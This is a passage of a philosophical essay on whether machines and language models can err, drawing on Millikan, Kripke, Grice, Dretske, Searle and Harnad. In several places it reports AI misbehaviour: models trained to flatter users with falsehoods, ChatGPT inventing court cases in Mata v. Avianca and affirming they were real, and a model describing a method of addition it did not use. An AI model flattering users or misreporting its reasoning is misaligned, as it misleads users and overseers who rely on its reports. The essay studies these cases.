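The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a standard that need not depend on anybody's wishes. She calls it a thing's *proper function*, which is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them exist. For example, animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so a heart that cannot pump is defective even though nobody designed it. Her theory of meaning builds on this idea, and Raleigh notes in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* that she explicitly offered the theory as an answer to Wittgenstein's problem about rules.

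Burgess would resist the step from history to purpose, because he thinks Darwinians can say that the heart moves blood around the body but not that it is *for* moving blood. Millikan could reply that she is positing only a history that a diseased heart shares with healthy ones, not a purpose in anyone's mind.

Because of that history, two physically identical circuits can be supposed to compute different things. A circuit with a stuck wire is supposed to add if factories kept making its design because earlier examples added. It is supposed to compute oddition if it is a later copy of the damaged version, which museums kept reordering for their doors. An adder that fell from the sky would have no such history, so there would be no standard by which its outputs could be wrong. Training a language model is at least similar to selection, because the procedure changes the weights in whatever direction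 improves the score. What the model is supposed to do would then depend on what earned a good score.

### Can training supply a standard?

In basic training, a language model receives real text with the next piece hidden and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training procedure then scores the model, usually by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual continuation. Lower scores are better. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, its score is about 0.11. If it favoured "Sydney" and gave "Canberra" only 0.2, its score is about 1.61, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make "Canberra" more likely.

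Even a model trained only to predict text can get something wrong, because it has to capture the patterns in its training texts and can do this badly. Rehak says that language models cannot make mistakes because the word sequences in those texts "are just as they are". That is true of the texts, but it doesn't ensure that the model captures their patterns well.

Rehak's claim about truth is stronger. If most of the training texts named Sydney as the capital, a model that predicted well would give "Sydney" a high probability and would often write a false sentence. When the model writes its own text, there is no hidden next word to compare it with, so the standard of prediction applies to its probabilities rather than to any single word. If "Sydney" follows in a tenth of similar texts, a model that predicts perfectly will write "Sydney" about one time in ten, and by that standard those false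 sentences are not errors.

Developers usually train models further, and some of this training undermines Rehak's claim. Suppose they ask a model questions about arithmetic and geography, check its answers against a key, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. The model's weights are then partly a result of its correct answers. The answer "Sydney" falls short of the standard that shaped the model, as well as of what its designers wanted. Rehak writes that truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for a model's responses and "cannot easily become so", but training against a key makes them relevant, at least for questions with checkable answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's false statements as errors, though it also argues that current training and tests reward guessing.

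This works only if the reward tracks correctness. In another common method, people rank a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. If they prefer agreement but the developers wanted the truth, a flattering falsehood meets the standard set by the model's training history but not the one the developers intended. A developer who retrains the model to stop the flattery is putting the intention first.

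A further problem is that a limited set of examples can fit more than one function. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) connects this problem with Kripke, who in his 1982 book invented a rival to plus called *quus*. It agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added numbers of 57 or more, all her past sums fit both functions. Similarly, if a model is trained only on sums up to a certain length, its examples fit both addition and a function that departs from addition for longer numbers. Barman and colleagues report that models were close to perfect at addition within the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed at longer lengths. The researchers examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range of sums the models could handle, but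 none eliminated the collapse.

We could call such a model a bad adder, or a good device for short sums. Barman and colleagues treat it as a bad adder, because extra digits make the input longer without changing the rule for addition. That seems right, but they know which rule to apply because they can already add, and they could not have identified it from the training examples alone.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

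Followers of the later Wittgenstein can deny that a model has made a mistake even if its output falls short of a standard. They rely on the distinction Müller used between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with one. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies a similar distinction to language models, a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate and correct what one does.

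Wittgenstein often used machines to think about this question, as Raleigh shows in a survey of his remarks. One example is a pianola, which plays from a roll of punched paper. It is hard to equate the meaning of the holes with the notes the pianola produces, because one in bad repair may produce hisses and bangs. Defining the meaning as whatever a pianola in good condition would play assumes that we already know which notes are correct. Wittgenstein also imagined a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and gave the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walked over its keys. He questioned whether it was calculating, since he thought signs belong to mathematics only because people also use them outside it.

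Proudfoot (2004) argues in *Robots and Rule-following* that Wittgenstein's emphasis on history and environment implies that most future robots, and perhaps all, will not use language, have concepts or reason.

One argument that machines break down but do not make mistakes assumes that every mistake involves following a rule. The philosopher Peter Winch held that the idea of following a rule is logically inseparable from that of making a mistake. If machines only conform to rules and do not follow them, it may seem that they can't make mistakes. But Roth (2003), in *Mistakes*, argues that many mistakes do not involve following a rule. He uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a man sets out to shoot his own donkey but shoots his neighbour's, having taken it for his. The man has made a mistake without misapplying a rule. This answers the argument but does not show that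 machines make mistakes, since it leaves open whether a machine such as an adder can take one thing for another.

The Wittgensteinian view also allows for error in the sense used in step 3, which requires a standard but not a rule-follower. A clock that is five minutes slow does not follow a rule of timekeeping, yet it shows the wrong time. Even if we reserve the word "mistake" for creatures that follow rules, we still need a word for what is wrong with the clock.

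### The same doubt about people

Kripke's argument is risky to use for separating machines from people, because his book presented it as a problem about people. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so you should have said 5. Your past answers can't refute her, because they fit both functions. Your habits can't either, since she can ask whether they are habits of adding or of quadding. Burgess points out that if you insist you mean addition, the sceptic can ask what makes the word "addition" mean addition.

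A designer's intention might settle what an adder is supposed to compute, but no human designed the brain. The same doubt applies to the adder's designers, who could intend it to add only if they meant addition by "add". If the lack of a physical fact about the right answer shows that machines cannot err, it shows that people cannot err either. Then the person who reads 1010 as the sum of 7 and 5 has made no error, though the defender of step 3 wanted to blame her for one.

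Ramos-Díaz avoids this result by distinguishing people from machines. He says that people evidently do follow definite mathematical rules, and concludes that they have capacities that go beyond matter. A defender of step 3 would then have to show that human thought is not wholly physical, which is much harder than showing that a computer runs a formal process.

Kripke's own reading of Wittgenstein gives a less drastic answer. As Barman and colleagues summarise it, a way of continuing a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, not because of some fact inside the speaker. On this view people can make mistakes, and a machine's output can also be wrong, because people correct machines' outputs all the time.

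Barman and colleagues still see a difference between a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, and a model under test, which faces only a benchmark. They describe a benchmark as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. That is a fair description of a test, but it is less clearly true of a model in daily use, whose users object to its answers and whose developers may retrain it. A child learning to add gets similar treatment, and she eventually gives reasons for her answers and corrects other people's. An adder does neither, but it is harder to say whether a language model's replies to criticism count as either.

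### Can norms govern an optimising system?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) bases the distinction between machines and people on how language models work. Sarma argues that we can evaluate models trained on human preferences against norms, but that norms can never govern them. A courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene". We can check either for accuracy, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth, which she can keep or break.

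Sarma says norms can govern a system only if it treats some limits as absolute and can stop when it is about to cross one. Preference training supposedly rules out both. It combines accuracy, politeness and everything else people value into a single score. In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 points and user satisfaction adds 10, and the system will sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 points of satisfaction. The system can't really stop either, because a refusal is just the output with the highest score. Penalties for bad behaviour don't help, since they only change the scores.

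Sarma applies this to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. According to Sarma, the system "correctly optimized" and neither malfunctioned nor lied. Sarma attributes the error to the people who treated it as capable of testimony.

If a model optimises "correctly" whatever it outputs, the word has the same weakness as in Dewhurst's account of the drifted gate. If Sarma means that the false citations earned the highest reward available, that is a factual claim that the court case doesn't support. Training tends to raise a model's average reward but doesn't guarantee the highest-reward answer to every prompt, so a model can fall short even by the standard of its own reward.

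The wider argument doesn't justify its step from how a model is trained to how the trained model behaves. Training uses scores to adjust the weights. When a user later asks a question, an ordinary language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and doesn't need to calculate a reward. Its weights reflect what scored well in the past, but that doesn't mean it will trade accuracy for satisfaction at a fixed rate. Natural selection also favours something like a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people who, as Sarma agrees, can treat some acts as simply impermissible.

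Sarma replies that people use optimisation without being fully determined by it, whereas it determines every step a model takes, but this difference is the point in dispute. Sarma's evidence includes models that agree with users' false statements and models that give reasons that did not lead to their conclusions, but people also do both.

Even if Sarma is right, the argument gives only limited support to step 3. A recording has no obligations to the court, but Sarma allows that we can evaluate its accuracy, and an inaccurate recording falls short of what the court needs. A defender of step 3 could still say that this failure does not belong to the recording in the way a broken oath belongs to the witness.

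## Is a wrong output a faithful report of what happened inside the machine?

According to step 3 of the argument, a wrong output is not an error by the machine, because every output accurately reflects the machine's state. If that is right, the faulty adder's output of 10 for 7 + 5 is the wrong sum but an accurate report on the circuit.

### What a stuck gauge indicates

The best case for this claim starts from a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between two uses of the word "mean". Grice pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". If he hadn't got measles, the spots never meant measles. Grice called this *natural* meaning. He contrasted it with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full.

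Suppose a car's fuel gauge takes its reading from a float in the tank, and the float jams halfway up. The tank runs dry while the needle still points to half, which misleads the driver. The needle's position naturally means that the float is at the halfway mark, which it is. It does not naturally mean that the tank is half full, because that would require the tank to be half full. Feser (2010) describes a similar example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a doorbell malfunctions. Its ringing is then a natural sign of whatever made it ring, not of a finger on the button.

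A mechanic who knows that a fuel tank is empty can work out from the gauge's needle that something has jammed, and programmers routinely find bugs by reasoning backwards from a wrong output. This works only because the output depends on what went wrong.

Grice's paper also distinguishes telling people something from letting them know it. A child who feels faint may let her mother see how pale she is without telling her anything. A photograph of a man's wife being too familiar with someone else would make him suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would not unless he thought the artist meant to inform him. If the adder's 1010 is like the photograph, it can be evidence about the circuit even though the circuit has told nobody anything.

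A natural sign, such as measles spots, cannot be false, but for the same reason it cannot be accurate in the way that a map or a witness can. Accuracy is a kind of success, and nothing would count as the spots failing to be accurate about measles. The phrase "faithful report" implies something that is guaranteed to be true, like the spots, and is also a report, like the bus bell, but nothing we have seen so far is both.

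### How a gauge can be wrong

If the states of a physical system mean only what they depend on, it is hard to see how any physical system could represent something falsely. This is a problem about brains as well as gauges, and Dretske tried to solve it with a theory of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold:

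- P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1
- P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if the probability that some is left, given the reading, is 1.

Dretske gives reasons for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say that we have the information that it is. With a lower threshold, information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If one signal makes a second 91 per cent likely, and the second makes some fact 91 per cent likely, the first may make that fact only about 83 per cent likely. If the threshold were between those two figures, each step would count as passing on the information, but the first signal would not carry the information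 about the fact.

By this definition, false information is not a kind of information, just as, in Dretske's comparison, a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. The jammed gauge carries no information about the fuel. But it seems to *misrepresent* the fuel, and the definition alone cannot explain how.

Dretske argues that some things have the function of carrying information and can fail to perform it. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts the patch in a desert, it still means water, because that type of mark has that function. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, extends the idea to instruments. A representational system is any system whose function is to indicate the state of something else, so a tachometer qualifies because its function is to indicate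 how fast an engine is turning. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, explains that a mere indicator cannot misrepresent anything because it has no function to perform incorrectly.

The jammed needle is therefore both a natural sign that the float is at the halfway mark and a misrepresentation of the tank as half full. The same goes for the adder, if its job is to indicate the sum of the two numbers entered. Its output, 1010, misrepresents two numbers that add up to 12 as adding up to 10. The defender of step 3 is right that this output depends on what happened in the circuit, but that doesn't rule out misrepresentation.

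She might reply that we have chosen the wrong meaning for the output. Richardson's cat, Zoey, has an internal state that normally occurs when someone pours food into her dish. Suppose the sound of marbles triggers it too. We could say the state means food and Zoey was fooled, but we could also say it means *food or marbles* and was correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Treating the damaged adder as a device for oddition likewise makes 10 the correct output for 7 and 5.

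The problem is worst for what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *crude causal theory*, which *Covariance II* explains as the idea that each occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it. Step 3 comes close to applying this theory to computers. But philosophers who work on these theories generally treat a theory's failure to allow for error as a reason to reject or repair it, not to conclude that errors don't happen. Stich, for example, requires that Dretske's account of belief plausibly explain misrepresentation.

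Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes a version of this objection that closely fits the adder. She argues that it could turn out that nothing in the world is coloured and that our experience of colour is mistaken in the same way every time. Theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have difficulty allowing for such a regular error, which she considers a serious problem for them. The damaged adder's error is just as regular, because its answer is 2 too low whenever both numbers are odd. A mistake that happens every time is still a mistake, so regularity alone doesn't mean that the adder is accurately tracking something else.

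None of this shows that Dretske's own solution works. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that his attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix a thought's meaning from those that don't. This disagreement matters less for gauges and adders than for thoughts, because people can decide what an instrument is for. We also don't need an agreed theory of how people mistake foxes for dogs to be sure that they do.

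### The adder as a report on itself

The defender may concede that 1010 misrepresents the sum of 7 and 5 but still claim that it accurately reports the machine's own condition. However, a state can cause an output without the output identifying that state. In one of Dretske's examples, you see Jimmy come through the door. Jimmy caused what you saw, but you can't tell from what you saw that it was Jimmy, because it could have been his twin brother Johnny.

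Different faults in the adder can also produce the same wrong output. Suppose the carry wire works, but the line that brings in the 2s bit of the first number is stuck at 0. The circuit then receives 0101 (5) instead of 0111 (7) and adds 5 and 5 to get 10. The table compares this fault with the stuck carry.

| Adder | 7 + 5 | 7 + 3 | 6 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
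| Lowest carry stuck at 0 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 2s bit of first number stuck at 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Someone who sees only a 10 on the display cannot tell whether anything is wrong, since a healthy adder outputs 10 for 7 + 3. If every pair of inputs is equally likely, the 10 gives her no evidence about which of the three adders she is looking at. In each adder, for any given first number, the sixteen possible second numbers produce sixteen different outputs, so every output has a probability of 1/16.

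She can infer more if she also knows that the inputs were 7 and 5 and that the correct sum is 12. Suppose that these are the only two faults an adder can have, and that in a batch of 100 adders, one has the first fault, another has the second, and the other 98 are healthy. An output of 10 then proves that her adder is faulty, but the chance that the carry wire is stuck is only one half. By Dretske's definition, the output carries the information that there is *some* fault, but not that the carry wire is stuck. To find out which fault it is, she has to try another sum, such as 6 + 5. She would have learned little from a correct answer to 6 + 5 alone, because the adder with the stuck carry wire gets that sum right, as it does three-quarters of all sums.

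The defender might complain that Dretske's standard is too strict, and many philosophers agree. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that signs carry information by changing the probabilities of states of affairs, relative to background data. By this measure the 10 is quite informative, because it raises the probability of a stuck carry from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. But it raises the probability of a stuck input line by the same amount, even though that line is working properly. Scarantino and Piccinini, in *Information Without Truth*, accept this kind of consequence and hold that, in the main senses of "information" used in cognitive science and computer science, something can carry information about a state of affairs that is not the case.

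The defender therefore faces an awkward choice. If she keeps Dretske's strict notion, a natural sign can't be false, but the 10 carries rather little information about the circuit. The looser notion lets the 10 carry more information, but it gives up the guarantee of truth that made natural signs attractive.

The machine's state and its inputs together determine the output, but the output doesn't determine the state. Three adders with 256 pairs of inputs each make 768 possible situations, and each output occurs in 48 of them. The phrase "accurately reflects the state of the machine" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the output is enough to determine the state.

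The output does identify the state of the output wires. A 1010 on a working display shows that they were high, low, high and low. Richardson reports a living example that Dretske discussed. Certain bacteria in northern oceans have magnetic detectors that steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into deep water. This keeps them away from the oxygen at the surface, which would kill them. Someone who holds a magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The detector still responds accurately to the magnetic field around it, but it no longer shows where the safe water is. The adder's output is likewise reliable about its nearest causes and less reliable about causes further back. If step 3 means only that the output wires were in the state that the display shows, it is true of nearly every machine, but it gives us no reason to stop saying that the machine made an error.

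What we can learn from an output also depends on what we assume. Dretske notes that a voltmeter's spring could weaken or break, and that we ignore these possibilities when we use the meter to measure a voltage. A shopkeeper adding up a bill assumes that the adder works and uses its output to learn the total, while an engineer testing the adder already knows the total and uses the output to learn about the circuit. The defender wants to treat every output as the engineer does, but most computer users don't already know the answer.

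### When a machine describes itself

So far the defender has been able to say that people misread the adder's output as being about numbers when it is really about the machine. The defender can't give this reply when the output is already about the machine.

A diagnostic program might check a disk by looking in a log of failed attempts to read data and printing "disk OK" if the log is empty. If the disk begins to fail in an area that nobody has tried to read for months, the log will still be empty and the program will still print "disk OK". As a natural sign, the message shows at most that the log was empty, but the sentence is false because it is about the disk, which is failing.

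*Natural Meaning for Natural Language* suggests that words and natural signs are not sharply distinct, because some instruments display information in conventional symbols and even in language. A working gauge might light up the words "half full" instead of moving a needle, and the words would then depend on the fuel just as the needle did. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that words can never be natural signs, and are only decoration on the sign the machine really produces. But it does not make the faulty diagnostic's output correct. When the words don't match the disk's condition, we have to choose whether to judge them by their causes or by what they mean in English, and the disk's owner needs to judge them by what they mean.

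Language models are a more striking case because they can describe their own working at length. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

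According to the researchers, the model learned to do sums and to describe them in different ways. Its descriptions imitate the explanations that people write, while training directly shaped how it adds, with no need to match those explanations. The sentence about carrying the 1 depends on the model's training and is in that sense a natural sign of it, but it appears to be false as a description of how the model got 95. The evidence is limited because the researchers traced the sum through a simplified substitute for the model, which could have missed part of the process. People may do something similar. An adult who knows by heart that 7 + 5 is 12 might still describe counting on from 7 if a child asked her how she did it.

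This experiment shows a self-description that doesn't depend on the process it describes. Later in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether a model's self-descriptions ever do depend on the processes they describe. He recorded a model's internal pattern of activity for a particular concept, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Because he had planted the concept, he knew what a correct report would be.

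When Lindsey planted a concept at the most favourable depth and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never reported detecting one. These results are better evidence than a fluent explanation that the model's reports are linked to its inner state, because the model could not have got the concept from the text of the conversation.

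A detection would also be good evidence that a concept was planted, but a "no" would be weak evidence that none was. If a concept were planted in 100 of 200 trials, and every answer except a correct detection counted as a "no", there would be about 20 detections, all correct, and 180 noes, 80 of them wrong. Still, 100 trials without a planted concept cannot prove that false alarms never happen.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. This is a problem for step 3 even in the cases where self-reports work best, because the answer depended on something inside the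 model but was still wrong about where the word had come from.

Anthropic has since replaced both models, and newer ones may describe themselves better. Any improvement would mean that more of their descriptions are true, which would be impossible if every output were automatically a faithful report.

### Human slips

If an output can't be an error when it reflects the state that produced it, then people never make errors either. Suppose a tired accountant adds 7 and 5 and says "ten". Her answer depended on the state of her brain, just as the adder's depended on the state of its circuit, so by this reasoning she made no error.

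Even if the brain is not a formal process and works quite differently from a computer, the accountant's "ten" still reflects what happened inside her, and that was supposed to be enough to excuse the adder's wrong output.

A better reply is that the accountant was *trying* to give the sum. She understood the question, would have said "twelve" if she had been paying attention, and will probably correct herself when someone points out the slip. Her answer falls short of a standard she accepts. In Grice's bus example, a conductor who rings the bell three times on a half-empty bus, signaling that it is full, has made a mistake. If damp wiring makes the bell ring three times, the driver may still wrongly conclude that the bus is full, but the conductor has done nothing wrong. The defender of step 3 thinks an adder is like the wiring, with no conductor to make a mistake.

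I think this is the defender's best reply, but it relies entirely on the claim that machines have no aims of their own. The accountant's "ten" reflects her brain state and is still an error, so reflecting an inner state doesn't prevent an output from being an error. The numbered argument introduces the lack of intentions only at step 5, to show that machines cannot tell the truth, so step 3 no longer follows from steps 1 and 2.

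The reply also assumes that an output can be an error only by its producer's own standard. The clock that runs five minutes slow already makes this doubtful, and Dretske's account of human error makes it even harder to defend. When a child who has learned the word "bird" points at an aeroplane and says "bird", Dretske thinks that something in her head has failed to do the job it acquired when people taught her the word. On his view, the child and the gauge both misrepresent because something fails to do its job, though the jobs were acquired differently. A defender who accepts this has to explain why teaching gives a child a standard of her own while training does not give one to a language model.

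## Are a program's symbols connected to anything outside the program?

A defender of the argument could try to explain the difference between the child and the language model by saying that the child's word "bird" is connected to birds, while the model's is connected only to other symbols. This is step 2 of the argument, that nothing grounds a program's outputs except its own formal process.

Step 2 could mean that nothing outside the program *determines* its outputs, so they would be the same whatever the world was like. That is false of nearly every computer in use. Step 2 could also mean that nothing outside the program gives its outputs any *meaning*, and that claim is much harder to assess.

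### What determines an output

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, uses peg solitaire as an example of a system cut off from the world. A player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg she jumped over, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. Neither the weather nor a fire in the building affects which moves are legal. The game doesn't even need pegs. Haugeland describes a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes that looks nothing like solitaire but is essentially the same, because every position and move in one corresponds to a position and move in the other. He calls such games *self-contained* and holds that all formal systems are self-contained.

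A computer's rules may be self-contained, but it usually applies them to input from outside. A calculator displays 12 because somebody pressed 7, plus and 5. The early warning system in Greenland raised an alarm because of the Moon. Haugeland uses the word *transducer* for a device that turns events into symbols or symbols into physical behaviour, and any computer with a keyboard or a camera has one. The claim that nothing outside a program determines its outputs holds only for a program with no input, such as one that prints the digits of pi.

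The defender can retreat to the claim that the world affects a program's outputs only by way of its input. Let W be the state of the world outside the machine, I the input and O the output. For a fixed program on sound hardware,

P(O | I, W) = P(O | I)

A program's output can depend on the world even though, once we know the input, learning more about the world doesn't help us predict the output. Suppose a thermometer sends a program the temperature, and the program prints "freezing" if the number is below zero. Once we know the number, knowing more about the weather doesn't help us predict what the program will print. But the number depends on the weather, so the printed word does too. A forecaster in a windowless office depends on her instruments in the same way.

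Some facts make no difference to a language model's answers. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and a country holds an election in June. If the prompt doesn't give the result and the model can't look it up, its answers about that election will follow the same pattern whoever won. Its answers about earlier elections do depend on who won, because the results affected what people wrote, and what people wrote affected the model's weights.

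### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for the claim about meaning comes from the American philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discussed programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked, people will say he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that the programs literally understood the stories, and Searle wanted to refute them.

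Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, and the symbols he sends back are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand it either. He later wrote that the argument rests on the simple logical truth that syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough for it.

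One objection is that the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. One could reply that a second system inside him does, but that system has only rules for which squiggle follows which, whereas the man knows that the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers.

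However, a person can carry out a process without understanding what it achieves. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, suppose that the rules simulate, in every relevant detail, a person who speaks both English and Chinese. If the simulation is causally equivalent to that person, the man is "but a cog in a larger system", and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it. Searle would reply that simulating understanding no more produces real understanding than simulating the weather produces weather. But some simulations can also be the real thing. As Nunes and Antunes point out, we could call an artificial heart a simulation of a heart or simply a heart made of different materials.

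The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind because programs are syntactic. In his parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe on paper is not crumbly, but someone who follows it uses flour and an oven. Similarly, a program on paper does nothing, but a computer running it has physical causes and effects.

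Searle holds that brains are machines and that only a machine could think. But he claims that running a program is never enough by itself, and that a thinking machine would also need causal powers equal to the brain's. The thought experiment doesn't establish which powers those are, or whether a computer with the right connections to its surroundings could have them. It supports step 2 only if a computer is nothing more than the program it runs.

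### Learning from a dictionary

Stevan Harnad, who raised the question of how a machine's symbols could have meaning of their own, built on Searle's argument. As Nunes and Antunes explain, he compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings, so she could keep going forever without finding out what any of them is about.

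Suppose a dictionary defines a *dax* as an adult *blick* and a *blick* as a young *dax*. From these definitions alone, we can learn that blicks grow into daxes, but not whether daxes are horses or oak trees. If someone points to a horse and says "dax", we can work out that a blick is a foal without seeing one. A learner therefore needs direct contact with only some of the things her words stand for.

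Harnad accepts that a computer's symbols can have a perfectly good interpretation. But he objects that this interpretation, like the meaning of the words in a book, is "parasitic" on what the symbols mean to us.

A pattern of symbols can be more informative than the dictionary makes it look. Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings like those in the table below. The strings are gibberish when read in the ordinary way, but they might be in code. There are over a trillion ways to match the machine's fifteen symbols with the digits and signs of arithmetic. The table shows the strings decoded in two of these ways.

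| Printed string | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

Both codes turn the strings into equations, but only the second produces true ones. Haugeland thinks the second is the better interpretation, because a stream of random falsehoods makes no sense as arithmetic. So we can learn a lot about what the symbols stand for from the pattern of the outputs.

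The way a program manipulates its symbols may not fully determine what they stand for. A working four-bit adder, for example, has sixteen patterns, from 0000 to 1111. It drops any carry out of the last column, so it adds like a clock with sixteen hours, on which 0 comes after 15. There are about 21 trillion ways to match the patterns with the numbers from 0 to 15, and exactly eight of them make all 256 of the adder's sums true on such a clock. One is the usual reading. Another multiplies each pattern's usual value by three, counting round the clock, so that 0111 stands for 5, 0101 for 15 and 1100 for 4. Given 0111 and 0101, the adder outputs 1100, which means 7 + 5 = 12 on the usual reading and 5 + 15 = 4 on the other, and both sums are true on the sixteen-hour clock.

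The adder's behaviour fits all eight readings equally well, but a connection to the outside world can favour the usual one. Suppose we attach a turnstile that sends 0001 when one visitor enters and 0010 when two do. Only the usual reading then gives the right number of visitors. The texts that a language model learns from form a much richer pattern than sixteen numbers do, so they may rule out far more readings, though not necessarily all but one.

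### Müller's dilemma

Müller would doubt that the turnstile answers the question. The pattern 0001 depends on a visitor coming in, but also on the gate turning and on a pulse in a cable, so something has to make it stand for the visitor rather than the gate or the pulse. He develops this problem into a dilemma for the theory that the human mind is a digital computer.

Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists in manipulating symbols that have meaning. If so, a mind needs meaningful symbols before it can think, so it can't have acquired them by thinking. A baby would have to be born with them. Fodor accepted innate meanings, but many people who like his theory of thought would prefer to do without them.

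If the symbols mean nothing to the system, it has to acquire meanings without using attention, interest or intention, because all of these are already about something. A causal link between a symbol and a thing is not enough, because the word "gold" has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Drawing on Hilary Putnam's later criticism of his own causal theory, Müller concludes that the link to the metal matters because speakers *desire to refer* to it. A purely syntactic system has no desires, so nothing determines which of a symbol's many causes it refers to. Müller therefore concludes that if the mind is a computer, its meanings must be built in.

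He thinks this puts a computer in a worse position than the man in the Chinese Room, who at least understands his English rules, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it.

Haugeland holds that a processor responds to its instructions as meaningful, a view Müller answered with the example of the vending machine. If Haugeland is right, no computer is purely syntactic, and even a washing machine's processor has meanings built in. That would undermine half of this dilemma, but it would do little to connect a machine's words to the world. A processor's instructions are about the machine itself, such as to copy a number from one place to another, so a processor could understand all of them without knowing what gold is.

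Müller's appeal to desire faces a more serious difficulty. A desire to refer to gold is itself about gold, and something must make it about gold. If that takes another desire, the explanation never ends. If it doesn't, then a process that involves no desire can connect a state to gold, and we need a reason why no machine could go through a similar process. Müller suggests that humans and other animals have something non-computational, and that desire is a good candidate. He may be right, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

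The dilemma is also about a mind that has to get its meanings without help. We would expect a manufactured machine to have built-in meanings, though they would be surprising in a baby. The machine's designers and users already want to refer to things, and the dilemma gives no reason why those desires couldn't determine what the machine's symbols stand for.

### Meanings from history and use

The idea that other people can give a symbol its meaning is part of *externalism*, the view that what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside her, such as how her community uses them and where they came from. Someone who can't tell gold from an imitation still refers to gold when she says "gold", because some people in her community can tell the difference.

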